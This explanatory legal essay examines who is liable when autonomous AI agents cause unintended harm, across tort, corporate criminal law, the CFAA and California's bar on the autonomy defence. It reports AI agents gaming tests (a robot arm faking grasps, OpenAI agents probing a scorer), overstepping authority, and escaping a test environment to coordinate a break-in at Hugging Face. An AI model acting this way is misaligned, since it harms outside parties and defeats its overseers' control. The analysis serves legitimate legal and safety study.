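# Who is liable when an autonomous AI agent causes harm that no human intended

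## How the law assigns blame for harm, and why autonomous agents strain it

When one person harms another, the victim can sue for compensation, usually under tort law, the body of rules on wrongful harm between private parties. If the act was a crime, the state can also prosecute. Both kinds of case require a person or company that can pay damages or be punished. An AI system can do neither because it lacks legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which includes being able to own property and be sued. When software causes harm, a court therefore looks for a human or company to hold responsible. Some scholars propose granting AI systems legal personhood.

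Finding the human responsible for a harm takes longer when an AI agent caused it than when a spreadsheet did. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps, often with nobody watching each one. Some AI agents have done damage that nobody ordered or wanted. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that liability law assumes, though lawyers seldom say so, that someone can trace a harmful act back to a human. The dispute is over whether that assumption fails for AI agents or whether they only make the tracing slow and expensive.

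### The legal tools

Judges make most tort law, and in the United States most of it is state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sorts torts largely by what the victim must prove about the defendant's conduct and state of mind.

Some torts, such as battery, require intent. A man who trips and falls into a stranger does not commit battery, because he did not mean to make contact.

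Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The standard example is a motorist who looks at a phone and hits someone. The victim has to show that the motorist owed other road users a duty of care, breached it by looking away, and so caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Courts are reluctant, for example, to compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property, such as the income a café loses when police close the street after the crash.

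In negligence, a breach counts as the cause of an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it and the link between them is close enough that it is fair to make the defendant pay. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause, and it depends mostly on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen this kind of harm. A driver who swerves into a lamp post could expect to hurt a pedestrian, but would hardly expect the resulting power cut to spoil vaccines in a clinic across town. Foreseeability also limits who is owed a duty of care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recounts that, since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), people in British law have owed care to their "neighbours", those whom their actions closely affect.

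Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour is liable even if the fence was good, because keeping a tiger is abnormally dangerous. Product liability holds a product's makers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defect in it. If a new toaster catches fire because of bad wiring, the buyer must show that the toaster was defective when sold and that the defect caused the fire, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

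Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. If a delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist while making deliveries, her employer is liable, though ordinarily not if she was on a weekend trip of her own. Agency law covers a wider set of relationships, in which a legal agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal. An estate agent acts for a seller in this way, but an AI agent is not a legal agent.

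Harm alone is usually not enough for criminal liability. Most serious crimes also require mens rea, which Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, describes as a "guilty mind", meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* gives the example of a glass that hits a person below after someone bumps into it. If the owner had thrown it at the person, he would have acted with intent. If he had balanced it on the edge knowing that it might well fall, he would have been reckless. If he never thought about the risk, he may owe damages, but his conduct would fit few serious crimes. The exceptions are strict liability offences, which require no mental state and mostly concern things like explosives and toxic substances.

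A company has no mind, so the law attributes its employees' intent to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* explains that under US federal law, a company commits a crime when an employee or legal agent commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a lorry driver dumps chemicals in a river to save his employer the disposal fee, the employer is guilty too, even if it had forbidden him to do it. Many states require more, such as misconduct by senior managers. A few regulatory laws allow courts to convict an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, even if she did not know of it.

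### How an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for

A user who asks a chatbot to draft an email gets text back and decides whether to send it. A user who tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may hear nothing more until the purchase is complete. Yao (2026) uses this contrast in *Acting with AI* to show how the causal chain lengthens. The software searches airlines, compares prices and enters the card details, and the user sees none of those steps in advance. Unintended harm usually comes from the steps the system chooses rather than the goal the user sets.

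One source of such harm is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train or test it by means its designers did not want. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes a robot arm that engineers trained to grasp objects, using a camera to score it. The arm earned points whenever the object appeared to be in its grasping area, so it could earn the same points by only appearing to hold the object from the camera's angle.

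Unintended harm can also come from a goal that leaves its limits unstated. Someone who hires a cleaner doesn't list the things the cleaner must not throw away. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a set of experiments on AI agents, found that a range of models overstepped their authority on tasks that were legitimate and solvable. It concluded that developers must preserve prohibitions throughout a long task as carefully as the objective.

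Harm can also arise between AI agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center described to Farrar an AI agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what did each part.

### A deleted archive

Suppose a firm called Alder tells an AI agent to cut its cloud storage bill. Alder's login also gives the agent access to a folder belonging to Birch, a client. The agent finds large files there that nobody has opened for a year and deletes them. The bill falls, but the files were Birch's only copy of its design archive.

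The developer built the model, the deployer put it into service, and the user gave it the task. Here, the deployer is a vendor that sells the software as a cost-cutting tool, and the user is Alder. One party may fill all three roles. Birch or a prosecutor could try any of the following routes.

| Route | Likely defendant | The missing or doubtful element |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional tort | Alder | Nobody at Alder meant to touch Birch's files |
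| Negligence | Any of the three | Foreseeability; perhaps damage, if a court counts lost data as pure economic loss |
| Strict liability | Any of the three | Tidying cloud storage is not abnormally dangerous |
| Product liability | Vendor or developer | Software may not count as a "product", and Birch must still show a defect |
| Vicarious liability | Alder | No employee or other person committed a wrong that Alder must answer for |
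| Crime by an individual | Alder's staff | Mens rea |
| Crime by a company | Alder | No guilty employee whose state of mind a court could attribute to Alder |

The last row is why Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, thinks the law is too narrow as well as too broad. It holds a company criminally liable only through an employee's crime, so it misses corporate misconduct in which no employee committed one. Critics have long focused on the breadth, objecting that companies answer for too much of what their employees do.

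*Operational Agency* (2026) reports that American courts often treat software as information or guidance rather than as a product, so the claimant has to rely on negligence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions another claim, unjust enrichment, in which a court strips a company of profits it made unfairly at others' expense. This claim is of limited use to Birch because the vendor made very little from the deletion.

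Most of the argument is about negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* identifies foreseeability as the obstacle for claims against users, because an AI agent may take hundreds of steps after a single prompt. It also accepts that a user can foresee the steps a task plainly involves. Cutting a storage bill plainly involves deleting files, but Alder may not have expected the agent to delete someone else's. How much that matters depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Almost anyone would predict that an AI agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, but few people would predict that it would erase a client's design archive through a shared login. Yao accepts that the broader description helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide the fault among user, deployer and developer.

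Warnings also change what a reasonable person expects. A United Nations panel of 40 experts found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the news outlet Rudaw. A firm that ran an AI agent with unrestricted deletion rights after that finding would struggle to argue that harmful deletions were unforeseeable. But Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of tort suits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which the public depends on them to do.

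### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody is responsible for some of these harms comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which predates all of the systems in question. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held responsible.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it: she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
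2. With ordinary machines, the operating manual hands control from maker to operator by specifying what the machine will do. If a man burns his house down with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. Where nobody had control, nobody is responsible. A technician who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, is not to blame, and society absorbs the cost.
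4. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Its maker can't predict what it will do in a given case, and neither can its operator. Since it learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it works and not a flaw someone could have removed.
5. Supervision often can't restore control, because the machine is too fast, knows more than the supervisor, or works where no expert is available.
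6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

Matthias concludes that we must either blame people for what they could not control, which is unjust, or admit a gap in responsibility. His examples include a robot pet that learns to save battery by galloping and knocks over a child, and a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting.

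The argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 4, and step 4 needs some updating. Many of today's AI models no longer change their internal parameters once in service, but their behaviour is still hard to predict because it depends on what they encounter. Step 1 is weaker as a claim about law than about morality, though Matthias treats the two together for most of the paper. In law, the owner of the tiger is liable even though he did not control the bite. Negligence does not depend on predicting the particular accident either, so a texting driver is negligent even though he has no idea which pedestrian he will hit. Matthias rejects the reply that makers can know their machines' error rates, because a statistic does not rule out errors. In negligence, though, ignoring a known error rate is often what makes someone careless.

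Philosophers still disagree about how much of the argument holds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into at least four gaps, covering culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the duty to prevent harm. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, a complaint about power that is rather different from his 2004 argument.

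### Three claims under one name

People who speak of a gap may mean that no one was at fault, that no one can prove who was, or that the party at fault cannot pay. Birch goes uncompensated in all three cases, but the remedies are very different.

Matthias's claim that no one was at fault would be true in Birch's case if Alder had limited the AI agent's permissions sensibly, the vendor had tested it well and the developer had trained it with care, and the deletion happened anyway. Better evidence would not help Birch then. Birch would need compensation that doesn't depend on fault, such as through strict liability or insurance.

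Suppose instead that one of the three was careless but the records don't show which. The vendor may have removed a confirmation step, or Alder may have switched it off, and nobody kept the logs. The useful reforms here are duties to keep records and rules that shift the burden of proof. Sometimes the problem starts earlier. Thousands of developers may copy and modify an openly released model, as Farrar notes, and then no single organisation is responsible for every version.

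In the remaining case, the careless party is known but is a start-up with no money. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the damages a court would award judgment-proof. Any compensation for Birch would then have to come from somebody else. Under joint and several liability, a victim may recover the whole award from any one of the defendants at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim bears 1% of the fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor one 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. If each defendant owed only its own share, the rich one would pay $1,000.

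The same study shows how blaming a machine can leave a victim worse off. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again. Some of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. The old rule of contributory negligence denies compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault, so under that rule a small shift of this kind could leave Birch with no compensation. The participants were online volunteers who did not deliberate with one another, so the percentages may not carry over to real juries.

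### The case that nothing is missing

Daria Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (2023) that much of the puzzle comes from the vocabulary. Kim objects to calling AI systems "autonomous" when they are automated, and to treating their "decisions" as anything more than calculated probabilities. People chose the data, the training method, the tests and the setting in which the system runs, so Kim considers the harm "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI. On this view, humans still have control, but it is spread among many people, and the court's task is to work out which of them mattered.

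Courts have dealt with uncertain causes before. When a brick falls on a pedestrian, the cause may be bad engineering, a careless builder or someone who dropped it on purpose. Kim lists the tools that already exist for such cases. A court can hold a defendant fully liable if the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, or can make each defendant pay in proportion to the probability of having caused it. It can also presume causation and leave the defendant to disprove it, or hold professionals to a higher standard than lay users. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly finds that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools for self-driving cars and other AI products. An article in Lawfare adds that AI developers already owe a duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk.

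Defendants could use the view Kim criticises to argue that they are not liable because the AI acted on its own. Yao notes that California has barred this argument, called the autonomy defence, as a standalone defence.

Parts of Kim's technical argument are out of date. Kim was writing in 2023 about systems that classify images or predict diagnoses. The article states that a machine-learning system cannot violate its constraints and instructions. That is true of the mathematical function engineers train it on, but an AI agent can disobey a written instruction to leave a folder alone. Kim also stresses that such systems are deterministic, giving the same output whenever all the conditions are the same. That could help with proof, because an expert might rerun the system and see what went wrong. It does little to make harm foreseeable, because a deterministic process can still be impossible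 to predict in practice, as a coin toss is.

Somebody gave the AI agent a login that opened Birch's folder, and somebody decided that deletions needed no approval. Birch's lawyers can ask whether each choice was reasonable, and that may well be enough to find a careless party in most such cases. But if every choice was reasonable, calling the harm AI-mediated does not make anyone liable, and Birch recovers only if some rule makes a party pay even though it was careful.

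## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face: hacking law and criminal intent

Birch could win damages by showing that one person was careless, but a prosecutor usually has to show that someone meant to commit the crime, or saw the risk and took it anyway. That would make it hard to prosecute anyone for the break-in of July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI got into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted them to.

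### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent software with a real vulnerability and scores whether the agent can exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It ran them without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure their maximum capability.

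OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

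Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the material the agents reached included a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) says Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that the material reached included five customer datasets, all of which appeared to relate to the test.

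The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI at first thought they wanted the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving anything, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their method too, which it did not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

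Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July, said so publicly the next day, and published a full report on 26 August. Above the Law reports that Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement when it first noticed the activity. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, and the two companies worked together on the repairs. A separate civil suit over the incident relies on California's bar on the autonomy defence. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed similar intrusions.

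### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Three of its offences might cover a break-in like this one, and they differ in what the defendant must have intended.

| Offence | Getting in | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | The defendant obtains information; the Act requires no intent to damage anything |
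| (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code | No access needed, but the defendant must knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B): damage after a break-in | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless damage |

A human hacker who did what the agents did would clearly violate (a)(2), since he would have got in without permission and copied data. OpenAI is a harder case because the access must be intentional. Its staff intended the agents to attack software, but they meant the practice targets. Similarly, the owner of a shooting range intends bullets to hit the targets. If one flies over the back wall and into a neighbour's house, he may have been reckless to build the wall so low, but he did not intend to shoot at the house.

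The offence in (a)(5)(A) would be even harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that someone intended the damage. The Act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying files may not meet that definition, but the agents also ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, which might meet it.

### Reckless about what?

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr, think the remaining offence is a plausible fit. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point out that (a)(5)(B) already contains a recklessness standard. They argue that a company disregards a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit vulnerabilities, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves the model some connection to the outside world.

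There is decent evidence that OpenAI had reason to worry. The paper that introduced ExploitGym, which OpenAI staff co-wrote, came out on 11 May. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* recounts that GPT-5.5 captured 210 hidden answers in that study, but only 120 counted, because in the other 90 cases it exploited a different weakness from the one assigned. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents in late May using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's security team made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed within days.

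There is also a case against recklessness. Finding a different hole in the software you have been told to attack is very different from attacking another company. OpenAI had also cut off direct internet access, and the repairs in July closed at least one of the routes the agents had used. OpenAI says the managers who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. A jury could reasonably find either recklessness or only poor communication.

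Even if the jury finds recklessness, the offence doesn't fit. Under (a)(5)(B), the defendant must access the computer "intentionally" and then recklessly cause damage. The provision would cover a man who deliberately logs into a hospital's network to look around and recklessly crashes a server. But the most a prosecutor could show about OpenAI is that it was reckless about whether its agents would get in. Cohen and colleagues quote the requirement of intentional access, but their argument about disabled safeguards does not show that OpenAI met it.

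They rely on two earlier cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to do damage, and the program needed no further direction from him after its release. The court held that intending the access was enough. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner sued over a remote software update that had unintended harmful effects, and a court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. The court was deciding only whether the civil claim could go ahead, not whether Porsche had broken the law.

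*Morris* shows that someone can be guilty of what a program does after its author stops directing it. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars, so only the consequences were unplanned. Neither case covers what happened at OpenAI, where the entry itself was unplanned.

A prosecutor might try to get round the problem with wilful blindness, the doctrine that a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that this could matter when a company gives vague goals to agents with known hacking skills and avoids asking how they achieve them. The law firm thinks intent is much harder to prove when an agent does something its operator neither anticipated nor authorised. It adds that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could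 change that, and OpenAI's case involved disabled controls and warnings of a sort.

Still, failing to pass a warning to the right manager is different from making sure the manager never hears it. Most of the public evidence on this point comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier incidents during training. Subpoenaed emails could reveal worse conduct. Even then, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that wilful blindness, which is a substitute for knowledge, can also make the access intentional.

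Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, does not expect a criminal case to succeed. In the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he explains that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Recklessness does not usually require near certainty, but Calo's version may be closer to what a prosecutor must prove under the hacking statute, because courts often treat people as intending results they knew were practically certain. Calo also thinks that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". This will help people who sue for negligence more than it helps prosecutors, since a company can foresee a break-in without being nearly certain of it.

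Hugging Face would have faced the same difficulties in a civil suit under the Act. Section (g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" to sue, so the claimant must still prove a violation, including the intent, though to a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) also lists a $5,000 threshold among the things a claimant must show, but a company investigating an attack of this size would probably meet it quickly. Section (g) also excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. This is a more serious obstacle, because a complaint that OpenAI built or contained its agents badly would come close to such a claim.

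### Whose access was it?

All of this assumes that OpenAI "accessed" Hugging Face's computers. The nearest authority on that question is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can find and buy things for a user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this on its site, and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity continued. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026.

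The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that injunction on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the "whoever" in the Act. It sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the browser on the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site.

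Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking statutes, which is not a final judgment, and sent the case back to the lower court. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what its assistant does.

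The ruling depends heavily on where the software was running. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' own servers, and that the judges did not decide whether a provider with enough control over an agent might count as entering a site itself. Wu would prefer courts to ask whose task the agent was carrying out. Under that test, a provider whose agent is carrying out a user's task would share the user's permission to enter, but would lose that permission if it used the session for its own purposes.

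The Hugging Face case is simpler in one way, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there was no customer to whom a court could attribute the access. If an agent is a tool and its access counts as that of the person using it, OpenAI is the obvious party to attribute it to, although OpenAI could argue that by then the agents were no longer doing the task it had given them.

But calling the agent a tool makes it harder for a prosecutor to prove intent. At a hearing in the Perplexity case, reported by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, observes that the question became irrelevant once the judges classified the assistant as a tool. Wu argues that, given the nature of present AI systems, the intent the Act requires must belong to a human. During the attack on Hugging Face, one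 agent's recorded reasoning included the words "This is arguably unauthorized." Those words would be close to a confession in an employee's email, but from a tool they are useful evidence only of what the tool was likely to do, and do not establish that any person had a guilty mind.

### A company without a guilty employee

The American rule of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer") makes a company guilty of its employees' crimes. English law is narrower, though Parliament has recently widened it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the English test as whether the person who acted was a senior manager acting within his or her authority. Both rules require a human with the necessary state of mind, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager.

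Prosecutors have sometimes built a case against a company without showing that any one employee was guilty, by combining what several employees knew. An American appeals court approved this method in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. In OpenAI's case, it would combine the knowledge of the team that saw the agents misbehave in May with that of the managers who allowed testing to resume in July, so the company would appear to know much more than any of its managers. But combining what employees knew cannot establish an intention to enter Hugging Face's computers if none of them had one.

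Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) considers what would happen if a comparable case arose in the United Kingdom. The basic offence, in section 1, requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and the law firm sees no such intention here. It says the law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm online. Section 3 covers recklessness, but only about impairing a computer, and the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised. A prosecutor would therefore face much the same obstacle as under (a)(5)(B).

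Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues think that the order and the recent incidents together may expose companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may well make an investigation more likely. But it creates no new offence, as Alston & Bird notes, and a president cannot remove the word "intentionally" from a statute. The order's example of "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" also sounds much more like a criminal deliberately using an agent to break in than a test that went wrong.

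Some state officials have turned to other laws. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws on 24 August, after fifteen states had demanded records and tighter controls.

### Treating the AI's conduct as the company's

If the law attributes only human conduct to companies, one answer is to change that rule, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes. According to Slabe, Diamantis thinks the assumption that a corporation can act only through natural persons is obsolete. Under this proposal, an AI system's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The law would in effect treat the AI as an employee for this purpose, and the rest of corporate criminal law could stay as it is.

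The AI would still have no state of mind to attribute. Diamantis would let courts infer a corporate state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove because these systems are complicated and expensive to investigate. The Hugging Face incident is probably about as favourable a case for Diamantis's approach as there could be. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in, and the agents left written reasoning. But the investigators could establish this because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and let them work on its premises, and a company facing prosecution would have less reason to cooperate so fully.

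Slabe also objects that attribution ignores how careful the company was. If the agent's crime is automatically the company's crime, a company with excellent safeguards is as guilty as one with none. The same is true of ordinary respondeat superior, but companies can train and discipline employees in fairly well-understood ways. Prosecutors would still have to match the agent's behaviour to the elements of an existing offence, so courts would have to decide what it means for software to access a computer "intentionally".

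The proposal's two conditions could also be hard to apply. OpenAI would argue that it did not control agents that had escaped its restrictions. It could add that it gained nothing from them, since an agent that cheats on a test ruins the measurement the company wanted. Prosecutors would answer that OpenAI chose the models, started the runs and could have stopped them. The outcome would depend on whether "control" means the power to start and stop a system or the ability to determine what it does. The second meaning would exclude most of the harms the reform is supposed to cover.

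### Punishing the failure to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer who is now a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, would create a new offence that does not depend on the AI's state of mind. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Deployment would include internal use, so a laboratory could not defend itself by saying it was only running a test. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

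The legal model is Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe also finds American precedents. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), upheld the convictions of executives for their employees' violations, but allowed an executive the defence of showing that he had been powerless to prevent them. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such failures.

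A trial of OpenAI for this offence would be about its precautions. Jurors would hear about the restrictions on internet access, the missing filters, what one team saw in May and why the tests resumed in July. Courts are used to judging such matters, and nobody would need to decide whether an AI agent can intend anything.

Slabe could have dropped the defence, making the offence one of strict liability. He is sympathetic to strict liability in tort, where the main aim is to compensate victims, and accepts it for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but he resists it for serious crimes. American courts have mostly confined strict criminal liability to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. A conviction is also meant to express condemnation, which would be weaker if a company could be guilty after doing everything right. Slabe also worries about deterring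 useful work. Society loses little by discouraging the transport of nuclear waste, which has one narrow purpose, but AI has many beneficial uses. He adds that a strict offence would be politically difficult to pass.

These reasons are sound, but some of them also count against Slabe's own proposal. The British fraud offence requires a crime committed by a human being, whereas his starts from a harm, so a company could be convicted when nobody, human or otherwise, had committed any other offence. He counts it as an advantage that prosecutors would never have to fit an AI's conduct to the elements of a crime. He describes the proposal as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. He is right that the company holds the evidence, which is his reason for reversing the burden. But a careful company that could not prove its care would still be convicted, and he objects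 to strict liability because it convicts the careful.

It is also unclear what would count as a reasonable precaution. Banks have had decades to learn what regulators expect of an anti-money-laundering programme, but laboratories that test hacking agents have no comparable settled standard, and the most informative evidence about what can go wrong comes from accidents. Companies might respond by producing paperwork, which is worth having but does not keep an agent off the internet. Cohen and colleagues already advise clients to document every decision about guardrails before making it, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness.

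Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how the industry behaves. The offence as drafted may be too narrow even for that, because it applies only to a defendant that both developed and deployed the system. OpenAI did both, but a security firm that ran the same test on a licensed model would only have deployed it, so the offence would not cover the firm. It would not cover Alder either, because Alder bought its storage-cutting agent from a vendor.

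## California's bar on blaming the AI, and the lawsuit that relies on it

Diamantis and Slabe propose changes to criminal law, but California has already changed its civil law. Since 1 January 2026, a company sued there over harm done by an AI system has been unable to defend itself by saying the AI acted on its own. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, relies on that rule in a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

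### What a defendant can no longer argue

The rule began as AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from her office, Krell mentions cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it covers developers, deployers and users. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning the share of blame that belongs to another person or entity.

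Suppose Birch sues Alder in California for negligence over the deleted archive. Alder can't tell the jury that the software chose to delete the files and that Alder is therefore not responsible. Birch must still prove that Alder took too little care and that this caused the loss. If Alder had limited the agent's permissions sensibly and nobody could have expected the deletion, Alder wins, just as it would have in 2025. Lee, Ryan and colleagues at the law firm Jones Walker agree in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026) that the statute is narrow and does not create strict liability.

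The bar may not remove much of the excuse. Alder can't argue that the agent caused the harm and Alder didn't, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and much of the same evidence would support both arguments. Judges will have to explain to juries which of the two conclusions they may draw from that evidence.

The rule could matter more when jurors divide up the blame. Many of the mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues blamed the AI, and a defendant in California can no longer ask real jurors to do so. The defendant can still blame the vendor, the developer or the victim. Some of the blame may then fall on the victim, as it did in the experiment, so the rule could occasionally hurt the people it is supposed to help.

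### How a non-victim came to sue

LASST sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The case appears to be the first public one seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to CNBC, as cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

The claim rests on section 502 of the Penal Code, California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission" or causing such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code.

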